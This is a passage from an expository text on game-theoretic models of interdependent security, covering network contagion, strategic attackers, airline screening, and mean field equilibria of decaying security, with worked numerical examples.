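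Players may not settle in an equilibrium. In *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy*, Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid (2019) studied the inoculation game with players who have no memory and see only their neighbours. After each round, one player copies a neighbour, and players with lower costs are more likely to spread their choice. Occasionally a player switches at random instead. The process never stops, so Chatterjee and colleagues calculated how often the network is in each possible state over the long run, and compared the average cost with the lowest possible cost. Nash equilibria were not always the most common states. When random switches were not too frequent, the average cost could be significantly higher than in the worst equilibrium.

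## Uneven networks and deliberate attackers: when some players invest too much

Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013) argue in *Network Security and Contagion* that selfish players don't always buy too little protection, even though one player's protection usually makes the others safer. If choices are strategic substitutes, one player's neglect puts the others in more danger, and they may respond by buying more protection than they would in the best outcome for all. Overinvestment can also occur when an attacker chooses its target, because a player that becomes harder to attack makes the others more attractive targets.

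### A player's own saving and its effect on others

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, an infection starts at a random node of a network and spreads to every node it can reach without passing through an immune one, as in the inoculation game. Unlike in that game, each player i chooses a probability xᵢ of being immune, at a cost of c(xᵢ). An infection costs its victim 1.

Let Rᵢ be the probability that the infection reaches player i, which depends only on the network and the other players' choices. Player i catches the infection with probability (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ, so each extra unit of immunity saves that player Rᵢ. This is the own effect. To find the effect on any other player j, Acemoglu and colleagues split the danger to j into two parts:

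Rⱼ = Rⱼ(without i) + (1 − xᵢ)Qⱼᵢ

The first part is the probability that the infection would reach j if i were not in the network. The second part is the externality, in which Qⱼᵢ is the probability that the infection can reach j only by way of i. A player who buys some protection stops at a lower marginal cost in equilibrium than in the best outcome:

Equilibrium: c′(xᵢ) = Rᵢ

Best outcome: c′(xᵢ) = Rᵢ + Σⱼ (1 − xⱼ)Qⱼᵢ

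For example, suppose a hub is linked to four outer nodes that have no other links, and nobody is protected. Wherever the infection starts, it reaches everyone. If the hub became immune, it would save itself 1 and each outer node 0.8, because the infection could then reach an outer node only by starting there. An outer node that became immune would also save itself 1, but would save the other four players only 0.2 each. The externality is therefore 3.2 for the hub and 0.8 for an outer node.

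Because one player's protection never harms the others, a selfish player never buys more than would be best for the group, given what the others are doing. But the others may invest differently in equilibrium than they would in the best outcome for the group, so this doesn't rule out a player investing more than they would in that outcome.

### A star with too much protection

Acemoglu and colleagues use the same five-node star to show how some players can invest too much. Their cost function is c(x) = x²(2.9 − 1.33x)/5. In the equilibrium they report, the hub is immune with probability 0.2 and each outer node with probability 1. In the best outcome for the group, the hub is immune with probability 1 and each outer node with probability 0.2. The expected number of infections is 0.16 in the equilibrium and 0.64 in the best outcome, so selfish choices lead to less infection than is best for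 the group.

The reported outcome is not an equilibrium, because an outer node could do better by buying less immunity. Full immunity costs it 0.314, while an immunity of about 0.45 would bring its spending and expected loss to a total of 0.291. The cost function also violates the paper's assumption that each extra unit of immunity costs more than the one before. An example with three linked players has the same faults. The published version, *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016), omits both examples from its main text and makes the general point in a footnote.

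The point survives with a simpler cost. Suppose immunity costs 0.3 for certainty and proportionally less for a smaller probability. There are then two equilibria in which every player makes a definite choice:

| Who is immune | Expected infections | Spending on protection | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hub | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Only the four outer nodes | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first is also the best outcome. In the second, the hub goes without because its neighbours are all immune, so the infection can reach it only by starting there, which has a probability of 0.2. Each outer node faces that same risk plus an equal risk from the hub, or 0.4 in all, so it pays the 0.3. The hub underinvests, the outer nodes overinvest, and the group spends an extra 0.9 to prevent 0.6 infections. (A cost curve that bent upwards very slightly would give nearly the same result.)

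The earlier star with 99 outer nodes also had an equilibrium that protected the wrong players, but that equilibrium had both more infections and more spending than the best outcome. With only four outer nodes, buying protection is worthwhile for all of them, so infection is lower.

### When underinvestment is certain

Acemoglu and colleagues looked for conditions under which players don't invest too much. If the network is symmetric and all players have the same costs, there is exactly one equilibrium in which everyone chooses the same level of protection, and that level is no higher than the best one for the group. A symmetric network can also have other equilibria, in which players choose different levels.

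For other networks, their condition is that the cost function be "sufficiently convex", meaning that c′(x)(1 − x) rises with x. In equilibrium c′(x) equals the probability that the infection reaches the player, so c′(x)(1 − x) is the player's probability of catching it. The condition therefore means that a player in greater danger buys more protection but is still more likely to be infected. The star with a constant price violates this condition. An outer node is infected with probability 0.2 if the hub is immune, but buys full immunity and is never infected if the hub is unprotected.

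If costs are sufficiently convex and the network has no loops, there is only one equilibrium, and it has at least as many expected infections as the best outcome. The result concerns total infections, so individual players may still overinvest, although the paper's introduction says that all of them underinvest. Acemoglu and colleagues extend it to symmetric random networks, to clusters of players joined without loops, and, up to a small error, to large networks in which loops are rare. The last extension is less general than it sounds, because in the large networks they prove it covers, each node has on average less than one working link, so an infection would soon die out anyway.

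The 2016 article has a stronger result for a narrower case, in which the cost of protection rises so steeply that everyone buys only a little. Every player then underinvests. In equilibrium, players buy protection according to how well others shield them from the rest of the network, but they should buy it according to how many other players they shield from each other. Acemoglu and colleagues call a node a gatekeeper between two others if every path between them runs through it.

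Suppose that in a five-node star, becoming immune with probability x costs a node 5x². In equilibrium the hub is immune with probability 0.093, only slightly more than the 0.088 for each outer node. In the best outcome the probabilities are 0.35 for the hub and 0.115 for each outer node. The hub's shortfall is nearly ten times an outer node's because infection can pass between outer nodes only through the hub. In some other networks, the node that buys the most immunity in equilibrium is not the one that should buy the most.

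### Well-connected players and large outbreaks

La (2015), in *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection*, studied a very large population of players with different numbers of links. Each chooses to buy protection, buy insurance or do neither. An unprotected player with d links expects this many attacks:

τ × (1 + d × e)

Here τ is the probability of a direct attack, and e measures the danger that comes through each link. Losses from repeated attacks add up, so the risk from other players doesn't discourage a player from investing the way it does in the baggage game, where disaster strikes only once.

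Players with more links face more attacks, so everyone with more than a threshold number of links buys protection and nobody with fewer does. The same players are protected in every equilibrium. The best outcome also has a threshold, and it protects at least as many players as the equilibrium does, so no player overinvests even though the network is uneven. The model includes how many links players have but not whom they are linked to, so it can't produce the star's bad equilibrium, in which the hub goes unprotected because its neighbours are protected.

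La then asked how easily an infection that starts at one node could spread to a substantial share of the network, which he calls a cascade. The answer depends on what makes the infection spread faster:

| Change | Players who buy protection | Probability of a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Infections usually travel more links before someone stops them | More | Lower |
| Each infected node is more likely to attack each neighbour | More | Higher |
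| Players have more links on average | Usually more | Usually higher |

La proved the results about protection in the first two rows and found the rest in simulations, so the rest may not hold for all parameter values. In the first row, a longer reach makes a cascade less likely, even though it should help an infection spread. This is because La calculates the cascade probability for an unusual infection that nobody stops, so the usual reach of infections affects it only by leading more players to buy protection.

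The third row is the most surprising, since the network becomes more fragile as more of its members protect themselves. La suspects that free-riding is responsible. As more players buy protection, each link becomes safer, so a player needs more links before protection is worth buying. With the costs in La's main simulation, a player with d links buys protection if d × e is above about 7.9. If e fell from 1 to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 8 links to 16, and players with 8 to 15 links would stop buying protection, even though each could pass an infection to many others.

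La contrasts this result with an earlier model by the sociologist Duncan Watts, in which adding links eventually makes a network stable again. He attributes the difference mainly to the players in his own model choosing whether to protect themselves. But the two models also have different infection rules. In Watts's model a node succumbs when a large enough fraction of its neighbours have, so one infected neighbour matters less to a node with many links. In La's model one infected neighbour can be enough however many links a node has, so extra links would help the infection spread even if nobody changed their behaviour. La's simulations don't separate that effect from free-riding.

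In a related model, La (2017, *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*) found that a player with a fixed number of links suffers fewer attacks as the rest of the network becomes better connected. This is probably because its neighbours then have more links and so buy more protection.

### Burglar alarms and hidden trackers

So far the infection has started at random, or with a probability that doesn't depend on anyone's protection. But a burglar can look for a house without an alarm.

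Suppose a street of ten houses has one burglary a year, which costs the victim 1,000. An alarm doesn't stop a determined burglar, but a burglar who sees one will choose a house without an alarm if he can. With no alarms, each household expects to lose 100 a year. The first to install one cuts its own expected loss to zero and raises everyone else's to about 111. The street still has one burglary a year, so the alarm has only moved the loss to the other houses.

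The alarm becomes more valuable as more neighbours install one, so the households' choices are strategic complements. It is worth 100 to the first household and 500 to the ninth. The tenth would pay up to 900, since it would otherwise be the only target. At a price of 90, every household buys an alarm whatever the others do. The street then spends 900 a year and still loses 1,000 to burglary, whereas the best outcome has no alarms at all. (Real alarms presumably also prevent some burglaries, which would make them less wasteful than this.)

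A hidden tracking device such as LoJack has the opposite effect. It can't divert thieves to other cars, and any arrests it leads to make every owner safer. Suppose that one hidden device among ten cars prevents 50 a year in losses, shared equally. The device is worth 50 to the street but only 5 to its owner, who will therefore buy too little of it. (A later section covers the measured benefits.)

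### An attacker who sees the protection

When infections can spread, protection against a deliberate attack can both divert the attacker to other players and block contagion. Acemoglu and colleagues, who credit the idea of diversion to a 1992 paper by David de Meza and J. R. Gould, added an attacker to their network model. Players first choose their protection. The attacker sees their choices and then picks the probability φᵢ of attacking each player i, to infect as many players as possible.

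If aiming were free, there might be no equilibrium in which each player settles on one level of protection. Suppose two players have no link between them, and the attacker always picks the less protected one. If their protection is unequal, the safer player can save money by cutting back slightly without becoming the target. If it is equal, either player can escape attack by buying slightly more. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore assume that precise aiming is costly. In the 2016 article, the attacker's cost is θ/2 times the sum of the φᵢ², where φᵢ is the probability of attacking player i, so a high θ keeps the attack close to random.

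Their example has two linked players with a marginal cost of protection of x/[2(1 − x)], and θ = 1/12. They report that each player chooses an immunity of 0.66 in equilibrium, compared with 0.63 in the best outcome. The functions they state give a higher equilibrium, of about 0.71, but the conclusion is the same. The figures for a random attack below come from the same functions:

| | Immunity of each player | Probability of infection | Total expected cost per player |
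|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, random attack | 0.59 | 29% | 0.441 |
| Best outcome | 0.63 | 25% | 0.436 |
| Equilibrium, attacker who reacts | 0.71 | 18% | 0.453 |

The best outcome is the same whether the attack is random or the attacker reacts to the players' protection, because equally protected players are equally likely targets. Players buy too little protection against a random attack, but they buy so much against an attacker who reacts that they are worse off overall than under the random attack, although they are infected less often.

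Whether one player's protection harms or helps the other depends on how strongly the attacker reacts. When one player becomes more immune, the neighbour is less likely to catch the infection from that player but more likely to be the target. In this example, the two effects balance at the best level of protection when θ is about 0.32. At that point, raising one player's immunity by ten percentage points shifts about eight percentage points of attack probability to the neighbour. If θ is lower, more of the attack probability shifts and the players overinvest. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar result for any network in which all positions are interchangeable. Players always underinvest if θ is at least 1, and they overinvest if θ is low enough and the cost of protection meets certain conditions.

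In an uneven network, some players buy less protection against a deliberate attacker than against a random one. For example, suppose a node joins several branches of a network. An infection that starts in a small branch must pass through this node to reach most of the network, so the more immune the node is, the less the attacker gains by starting there. The attacker then turns to the larger branches. The node benefits from this change if those branches are farther away, so it buys extra protection, but if they are close by, the change puts the node in more danger and it buys less.

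### An attacker who can't see the protection

Chan and colleagues also made the attacker a player, but in their interdependent defence games the attacker and the defenders choose at the same time. The attacker can work out how likely each defender is to invest but can't see whether it has done so. A defender therefore can't divert an attack by buying protection.

The attacker can strike at most one target. Chan and colleagues assume that a defender would invest in protection if it knew it was the target and faced no danger from others, and that attacking an unprotected target is worth the cost. They prove that, under these assumptions, no equilibrium exists in which every player makes a definite choice. If a defender knew it would be attacked, it would protect itself, and the attacker would choose another target or give up. If the defenders knew no attack was coming, they would drop their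 protection, and attacking would be worthwhile again.

Researchers have found all the equilibria in which players choose at random, for the case in which protection stops only direct attacks. In an example with two airlines, an attack on one that isn't screening destroys that airline's plane with probability 0.2 and the other airline's with probability 0.1. Each plane is worth 1,000, screening costs 60, and an attack costs the attacker 30, measured on the same scale as the damage.

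In equilibrium, the attacker strikes each airline with probability 0.3 and stays away with probability 0.4. An unscreened airline's expected loss from a direct attack is 0.3 × 200 = 60, which equals the price of screening, so the airline is willing to choose at random. Each airline screens 90% of the time, so the attacker's expected gain from an attack is 0.1 × 300 = 30, which equals the cost of attacking. If screening cost 90, the airlines would still screen 90% of the time, but the attacker would strike each with probability 0.45.

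The discouragement found in the baggage game also disappears here. There is at most one attack, so a plane can't face both a bomb in the airline's own baggage and another in a bag transferred from a partner. An airline's decision to invest therefore depends only on its own probability of being the target.

The attacker also gives airlines a reason to act as if they cared about their partners. An airline that could pass on more damage is a better target, so it has to screen more often to deter the attacker. If the expected damage from an attack on one airline were 600 instead of 300, that airline would screen 95% of the time.

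This protection can collapse when there are more targets. Suppose there are four identical airlines, screening costs 60 again, and an attack on an unscreened airline still does 300 of expected damage. Screening is worthwhile for an airline only if the attacker strikes it with probability at least 0.3, which can't be true of all four because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. If only some airlines screened, the attacker would avoid them, and they would have no reason to continue. In equilibrium nobody screens, the attacker always strikes, and each airline has an expected loss of 75. If they all screened every time, an attack would not be worthwhile, and each would lose only the 60 it spends on screening. A deliberate attacker can therefore cause underinvestment as well as overinvestment.

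Chan and colleagues also simulated the game on a map of 27,106 of the networks that make up the internet, this time with protection that blocked nearly all contagion. When every network had the same loss and the same price of protection, no network invested in any equilibrium they found, even though the price was only a thousandth of the loss. With a single attack and thousands of possible targets, each network's chance of being hit was too small to justify even that price. When they varied the costs and losses at random, some networks invested.

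## Security that wears out: the game with a large population over time

In most of the games so far, players choose their protection once, but real protection fades. As antivirus software goes out of date, a computer can become easier to break into. Its owner has to keep deciding whether to top up its security, while thousands of other owners do the same. Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, worked out how such a game settles into an equilibrium. The journal version is *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2013). The theory also covers film recommendations and the search for trading partners, but interdependent security is the example they simulate.

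### The player's problem

Time passes in periods. In the simulations, a player starts each period with a security level x, a whole number from 0 to 50. It can buy a extra points, up to 25, at a price of c each. Its level in the next period is

x + a + W

where W is a random change of −1, 0 or +1, and the result can't go below 0 or above 50. When Adlakha and Johari describe a computer cluster, they make W negative on average, because security deteriorates if nobody maintains it. Their first simulations are milder. W is −1 and +1 equally often, 40% of the time each, so security fluctuates without wearing out on average. They then make the falls more common, with effects that the next section covers.

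A player's payoff in each period is

−p(x) − (1 − p(x))η − ca

All three terms are costs, so they have minus signs. The first, p(x), is the probability that the player catches an infection through its own weakness. An infection costs 1, so this is also the expected loss. In the simulations p(x) = 1/(1 + κx), where κ (kappa) measures how much protection each point of x gives. At κ = 0.05, a player at level 0 is certain to catch an infection, one at level 20 has a 50% chance, and one at level 50 has a 29% chance.

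The second term is the loss from contagion. Each period the player exchanges data with one other player, picked at random. The symbol η (eta) is the average of p over the other players, and so the probability that this contact passes on an infection. (The preprint calls η the average security level, although a high η means poor security.) The factor 1 − p(x) is included because, as in the baggage game, a second infection in the same period does no extra harm. The third term, ca, is the price of the points the player buys.

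An infection causes the player a loss of 1, then ends without lowering x. A contact passes on only infections that began with its own weakness, so an infection still travels just one link.

Players also care about the future. A payoff in the next period counts for β = 0.75 of the same payoff now, one in the period after that for 0.75², and so on. Points bought today start to help in the next period, so a point that lasts forever is worth 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3 times its benefit per period.

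### Why a safer population makes security worth more

The player's total probability of infection is p + (1 − p)η, which is the same as η + p(1 − η). Only the second part depends on the player's own security, so the benefit per period of a little more security is

−p′(x)(1 − η)

Here p′(x) is the (negative) change in p for each extra point. The factor 1 − η is the chance that this period's contact is harmless, and it rises as the other players become safer. The players' choices are therefore strategic complements.

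For a player at level 10 with κ = 0.05, one more point lowers p from 66.7% to 64.5%. If η is 0.9, this lowers the total probability of infection by only 0.2 percentage points, because the contact would probably have infected the player anyway. A lasting point is then worth about 0.006, compared with about 0.013 at η = 0.8 and about 0.045 at η = 0.3. If points cost 0.01 each, the player would buy at η = 0.8 but not at η = 0.9.

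Nobody free-rides in this game, since other players' security never makes a player's own security less useful. Players still buy too little because they are discouraged when others are careless and because they ignore the benefit to others. On average, each player is the contact of one other player in each period, and that other player would have escaped a direct infection with probability 1 − η. Extra security therefore saves others −p′(x)(1 − η) in total, the same amount it saves its owner, so a player gets half of the benefit it creates, whatever the distribution of security levels.

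Discouragement depends much more on the parameter values. In the simulations η can't fall below 0.29 and can be as high as 1, so whether security is worth buying can depend almost entirely on what the others do. If every infection probability were a hundred times smaller, η would lie between 0.003 and 0.01, and the benefit of a point would vary by less than 1% with the others' behaviour. The effect would then be weak, as in the baggage game, though a longer period or more contacts per period would strengthen it.

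### Mean field equilibrium

In principle, a player's best purchase depends on the security level of every other player, now and later. The usual solution for games over time, Markov perfect equilibrium, lets strategies depend on everyone's level, but such strategies soon become unmanageable as the number of players grows. With 50 players and 51 possible levels, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to spread the other 49 players over the levels, and a strategy has to specify a purchase for each of these ways.

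Adlakha and Johari use a simpler concept, which other researchers had developed under several names. The "mean field" comes from physics, where the average effect of a huge number of particles is easier to handle than the particles themselves. In a very large population, individual ups and downs cancel out and the share of players at each level stays almost constant. A player then needs to know only its own level and that constant distribution. The equilibrium has four parts:

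1. Every player conjectures the same distribution f of security levels and expects it to last.
2. Given f, each player finds its best strategy μ, a rule for how many points to buy at each level x.
3. When everybody follows μ, the population settles into some long-run distribution.
4. That distribution is f, so the conjecture was correct.

Steps 1 and 2 give a player's best response to the population as a whole instead of to particular opponents. Step 4 is the consistency condition, without which players could make sensible choices based on a false belief. In a mean field equilibrium, individual players still move between levels, but as many enter each level as leave it.

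A stripped-down version of the game makes the steps easy to follow. Suppose there is no luck, levels needn't be whole numbers, and players rent security at 1/160 per point per period. (With β = 0.75, this is like paying 3/160 for a point that lasts.) A player rents points until the benefit of another falls to the price, which for κ = 0.05 means

1 + 0.05x = √[8(1 − η)]

or x = 0 if the right-hand side is below 1. If everyone conjectures the same η, the results are:

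| Conjectured η | Best level x | η that results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 4.7 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 11.0 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 27.3 | 0.42 |

The conjecture is correct in three rows, so there are three equilibria, at levels 0, 4.7 and 20. At level 0, everyone catches an infection every period, and no one rents any security because the contact would make it useless. Each player's cost is 1 per period. At level 20 the cost is 0.875, with 0.75 from the 75% chance of infection and 0.125 from rent. The best level for everyone is 47, at a cost of 0.80. The gap between 20 and 47 arises because players ignore the benefit to others, and the further drop to 0 comes from discouragement.

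### Why an equilibrium must exist

In the full game, a conjecture is a distribution of players' security levels, so the proof needs a way to say that one population is safer than another. Adlakha and Johari use stochastic dominance. A distribution f′ dominates f if, for every level y, the share of players at or below y is no larger under f′ than under f. (The preprint reverses this inequality.) For example, a population with half its players at level 10 and half at 30 dominates one with half at 10 and half at 20. Some pairs can't be ranked this way. If one population has everyone at 20 and another has half at 10 and half at 40, neither dominates, because the second has more players at the bottom and more at the top.

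The proof then shows that a safer conjecture leads to a safer result. Bellman's equation gives the best strategy for a given f. In it, the value of level x today is the highest achievable sum of today's payoff and β times the expected value of next period's level. Because the payoff has complementarities, the advantage of starting at a high level instead of a low one grows as f becomes safer, so players aim for higher levels.

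The general theory requires the benefit of buying points to rise with the player's current level, x. But security has diminishing returns, so a player at level 10 often has more to gain from another point than a player at 40. Adlakha and Johari avoid this problem by having the player choose a target level, h = x + a, at a cost of c(h − x), instead of choosing the amount a to buy. A high target costs less for a player who is already near it, so the best target never falls as x rises, though the amount the player buys may well fall.

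With the same random wear, higher targets produce a distribution that dominates the old one. The map from conjecture to strategy to long-run distribution therefore preserves the ranking, and Alfred Tarski's 1955 fixed-point theorem completes the proof. By this theorem, an order-preserving map on a complete lattice leaves at least one point unchanged. Distributions over a single security level form a complete lattice because every collection of them has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

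A simple case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose security is a number between 0 and 1, and a graph shows the level that results from each conjectured level. The graph starts on or above the diagonal, because no result is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no result is above 1. To cross the diagonal without touching it, the graph would have to jump downwards, but a graph that never falls can only jump upwards. So it meets the diagonal somewhere, and there the conjecture is correct. The argument doesn't require the graph to be continuous, which helps in a game where a slightly safer crowd can make players suddenly start to invest.

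The method is less suited to security with several dimensions, such as up-to-date software and well-trained staff, because distributions over two or more dimensions don't generally form a lattice under stochastic dominance. Adlakha and Johari explain how to replace Tarski's theorem with one that requires continuity, but their change of variable, from purchases to targets, works only for a single dimension.

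### The largest and smallest equilibria

Tarski's theorem also implies that there is a largest and a smallest equilibrium among the mean field equilibria in which players with more security aim at least as high as players with less. The distribution of the largest dominates every other, and every other distribution dominates that of the smallest. Equilibria in between may not be comparable with one another.

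All players would choose the largest equilibrium if they could. In their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) state that in games with complementarities, the largest equilibrium is best for everyone if each player gains when the others do more. The same reasoning works here, because a player who moved from a less safe population to a safer one could keep its old strategy, pay the same for it and catch fewer infections.

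The theorem doesn't establish whether the largest and smallest equilibria differ. Dianetti, Federico and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models for large oligopolies with strategic complementarities*, used similar methods to study competing firms and related the emergence of several equilibria to how strongly the firms interact. Multiple equilibria require strong interaction in the rental game too. If contacts were harmless, each player would choose level 37 whatever the others did. *Mean Field Equilibrium*, a later article on a broad class of such games, gives conditions under which there is only one equilibrium. Order-based methods also work for games in which players decide when to stop. *A new probabilistic approach for mean field games of optimal stopping* (2026) proves that a smallest and a largest equilibrium exist in those games.

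### How players could get there

An equilibrium is more believable if ordinary players could find it. In the standard process, best-response dynamics, players work out where everyone's present strategies will eventually lead, respond to that final distribution, and repeat. Adlakha and Johari prove that this process converges but doubt that anybody would behave this way. They propose myopic learning instead. Each period, players look at the current distribution, assume it will last forever, and follow the best strategy on that assumption for one period.

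If everyone starts at the lowest security level, the distribution of levels becomes safer every period and converges to the smallest equilibrium. If everyone starts at the highest level, the distribution becomes less safe every period and converges to the largest equilibrium. Both results require payoffs and random changes to vary continuously with players' actions and the distribution. While security is rising from the lowest level, players are always too pessimistic because they expect the others to stay where they are. Their beliefs end up correct, but they may be in the worst equilibrium.

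The simulations begin with every player at level 0, where η is 1. Nobody buys security in the first period, because a contact is certain to infect them whatever they do. By chance, 40% of the players then rise to level 1, which lowers η to 0.98, and the population begins to climb. Without these chance rises, nobody would ever leave level 0, however cheap security was.

In the rental game, players who start at level 50 move to 27.8, then 23.1, then 21.4, and approach 20. Players who start at 0 stay there. The middle equilibrium, at 4.7, is the dividing line, so a population that starts at 6 climbs to 20 and one that starts at 4 falls to 0. Adlakha and Johari's convergence proofs cover only the two extreme starting points. For ordinary games with complementarities and continuous payoffs, Vives and Vravosinos report that repeated best responses from any starting point approach the range between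 the smallest and largest equilibria.

Adlakha and Johari suggest that the low starting point suits a population that has just gained access to a better security technology. They compute every equilibrium from that point, so their graphs show the smallest one, and a safer equilibrium may exist at the same price and rate of decay.

Lee, Rengarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games with Strategic Complementarities*, studied players who occasionally make mistakes and don't know the probabilities in the game. Each player takes a random action with a small, known probability and allows for this when choosing a strategy. They proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists and that learning one period at a time converges to it. In a large population, players can also estimate the unknown probabilities from what happens to everybody else.

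### Fifty players or a thousand

The mean field equilibrium assumes an infinite population, but it nearly holds for a large finite one. Suppose all players but one follow the mean field strategy, and their starting levels are drawn at random from the equilibrium distribution. As the population grows, the most the remaining player could gain by switching to any other strategy, even one that tracked every opponent, shrinks to zero. This result requires payoffs to be bounded, and both payoffs and random changes to vary continuously with actions and the distribution.

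Adlakha and Johari tested the learning process with 50 players and with 1,000, running it for 1,000 periods at κ = 0.05 and c = 0.05. With 50 players, the distribution of security levels could be far from the theoretical one, and the errors accumulated over time. With 1,000 players, the final distribution was very close to the theoretical one.

This test is demanding for the smaller group, because 50 players can't spread smoothly over 51 levels. But players' payoffs depend on the others only through η, which varies much less than the distribution does. If levels are spread evenly from 0 to 50, the average infection probability of 49 randomly drawn players typically differs from the theoretical value of 0.50 by about 0.03, and that of 999 players by about 0.006. The mean field strategy may therefore be nearly optimal in a group of 50 even though the group's distribution is uneven. This test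 doesn't show whether it is, because it measured distributions and not how much a player could gain by deviating.

In this game everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If some players matter much more than others, an average can't stand in for them even in a large population, as with the hub in the earlier network of one hub and 99 outer nodes. An average is also less useful when a shock hits everyone at once. If a newly discovered flaw weakened every computer on the same day, the changes in their security wouldn't cancel out, and owners would do better to respond to the news than to a long-run average.

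### If security also stops infections from contacts

The complementarity depends on the payoff's assumption that a player's own security has no effect on whether a contact's infection gets through. This is reasonable if the harm happens on the contact's side, as when a business partner loses a file of your customers' details. It fits antivirus software poorly, because a virus scanner checks files from colleagues as well as strangers, yet Adlakha and Johari give antivirus software as an example of the investment they have in mind.

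Suppose instead that an infection from a contact has to get past the same defences as any other, and does so with probability p. The probability of infection becomes

p + (1 − p)pη

and the benefit of a little more security becomes

−p′(x)[1 + (1 − 2p)η]

If p is above one half, 1 − 2p is negative, so a safer population still raises the benefit. If p is below one half, meaning a player will probably escape the danger in a given period, a safer population lowers the benefit and the choices are substitutes. With κ = 0.05, the switch comes at level 20. This agrees with the earlier rule that choices are complements when protection blocks a share of contagion smaller than p. Here security blocks a share 1 − p, which is smaller than p only if p exceeds one half.

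In the rental game, at the same price as before, the change is dramatic:

| Level of all the others | Best level if contacts' infections always get through | Best level if security stops them too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 43 |
| 20 | 20 | 41 |
| 40 | 26 | 40 |
| 50 | 28 | 39 |

When the others have no security, a player gives up on it too if security is of the weaker kind, but buys the most if it is of the stronger kind. With the stronger kind, the only equilibrium is at about level 40, a little below the best common level of 45. Players free-ride a little, since each would buy more if the others bought less, but they end up far safer than at level 20 or 0.

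In the full game, where outcomes are random and security wears out, the population would contain players above and below level 20. As others became safer, the weakly protected would tend to buy more protection and the well protected less. Conjecturing a safer population might then lead to a less safe one, and Tarski's theorem would no longer apply. An equilibrium could still exist, but proving it would require a theorem based on continuity. The ordering of equilibria and the convergence of learning would no longer be guaranteed.

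Other large-population games, such as La's 2017 model, instead assume that a player's investment gives the same probability of infection whether an attack comes directly or through another player.

Lee and colleagues use a third version, in which infection damages security itself. Each infection lowers a player's health, and the chance of infection depends on the population's average health but not on the player's own. They treat this as a game of complementarities, reasoning that precautions by others make a player's own precautions more rewarding. That isn't guaranteed either, because a more dangerous population can make precautions more valuable. If each point of health helps less than the one before, an extra point is worth more to a player weakened by infection than to a healthy one, unless the player is so weak that the infection would wipe out the extra point too. Adlakha and Johari's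 security game avoids this problem because the rate at which a player's security wears out doesn't depend on other players.

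## How the equilibrium changes with the cost and the decay of security

Comparative statics compares a game's equilibria before and after a parameter changes. For security that wears out, the most important parameters are the price c of a point of security and the transition parameters, which govern how a player's security level changes from one period to the next. In the one-period baggage game, a higher price could only switch airlines from screening to not screening, but in the large-population game it shifts the distribution of security levels, and a small increase can eliminate an equilibrium.

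### The smallest and largest equilibria

Adlakha and Johari consider a family of games that differ only in a parameter θ. Every game in the family must have the complementarities that their existence proof requires, and all the games share the same levels, actions and discount factor. They add two conditions:

1. The payoff has increasing differences in (x, a, f) and θ. In other words, the gain from a higher level x, a higher action a or a safer population f is at least as large when θ is higher.
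2. A higher θ never makes next period's distribution of levels worse, in the sense of stochastic dominance, and it improves that distribution at least as much when x, a and f are higher.

Under these conditions, the smallest and largest equilibrium distributions rise or stay the same as θ increases. In the earlier picture, a higher θ lifts the whole graph, so the first and last points where it meets the diagonal move up or stay where they are.

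The theorem covers only the smallest and largest of the equilibria in which players with more security aim for a level at least as high as players with less. It doesn't establish which way the equilibria in between move, or how much any equilibrium changes. The theorem also holds if an equilibrium doesn't change. Because it compares games with the same discount factor, it doesn't establish what happens when players are more patient.

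Adlakha and Johari give a rebate proportional to a player's security level as an example of a suitable parameter, and it meets both conditions. The price of a point of security doesn't quite meet them. A player who starts at level x and chooses a target level h pays c(h − x), so a lower price makes a high target more attractive but a high starting level less valuable, since the points a player already has replace cheaper purchases. The conclusion still holds, because each of those points saves at most one later purchase and players discount later savings.

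When security has diminishing returns, slower decay helps players at low security levels most, so it can weaken the incentive to choose a high level. This violates the theorem's second condition, so the theorem doesn't show how the rate of decay affects the equilibrium.

### Price and wear in the simulations

Adlakha and Johari computed the equilibrium at prices of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, with κ = 0.05, everyone starting at level 0 and the other settings unchanged. After 1,000 periods, the distribution of security levels was lower at higher prices. They remark that even small changes in price can shift the equilibrium substantially, although the highest price here is ten times the lowest.

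At the highest price, 0.05, nobody seems to buy any security. With these settings, a point of security is worth at most about 0.106 × (1 − η) to a player when nobody is buying, where η is the probability that a contact passes on an infection. Buying at that price therefore makes sense only if η is below about 0.53. Without purchases, random increases in security lower η only to about 0.56 after 1,000 periods.

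Adlakha and Johari tested the effect of wear at the same price of 0.05. They raised the probability of losing a point from 40% to 45% and then 50%, and lowered the probability of gaining one from 40% to 35% and then 30%. Security therefore drifted down by an average of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points a period. Even the smaller drift concentrated the population near the bottom. If nobody buys, the average level after 1,000 periods is about 20 without drift, 3.5 with the smaller drift and 1.5 with the larger.

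Adlakha and Johari conclude that a network administrator should try to stop individual players' security from depreciating quickly. The simulation supports this for players who don't maintain their security, but it doesn't test how depreciation affects players who pay for upkeep.

### A worked example of decay

A simplified game without luck can fill this gap. Suppose security loses a share d of its level each period, so a player at level x who buys a points has (1 − d)x + a points in the next. As before, the probability of a direct infection is p(x) = 1/(1 + κx).

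One more point costs c today. In the next period it lowers the player's risk, which is worth −p′(x)(1 − η), and it leaves 1 − d of a point that the player no longer has to buy. Both benefits arrive a period later, so the player multiplies them by the discount factor β. Buying stops when

c = β[−p′(x)(1 − η) + c(1 − d)]

or, rearranged,

−p′(x)(1 − η) = c(1/β − 1 + d)

The right-hand side is the cost of keeping one point for one period. The term c(1/β − 1) is the cost of paying in advance, and cd is the cost of replacing what decays.

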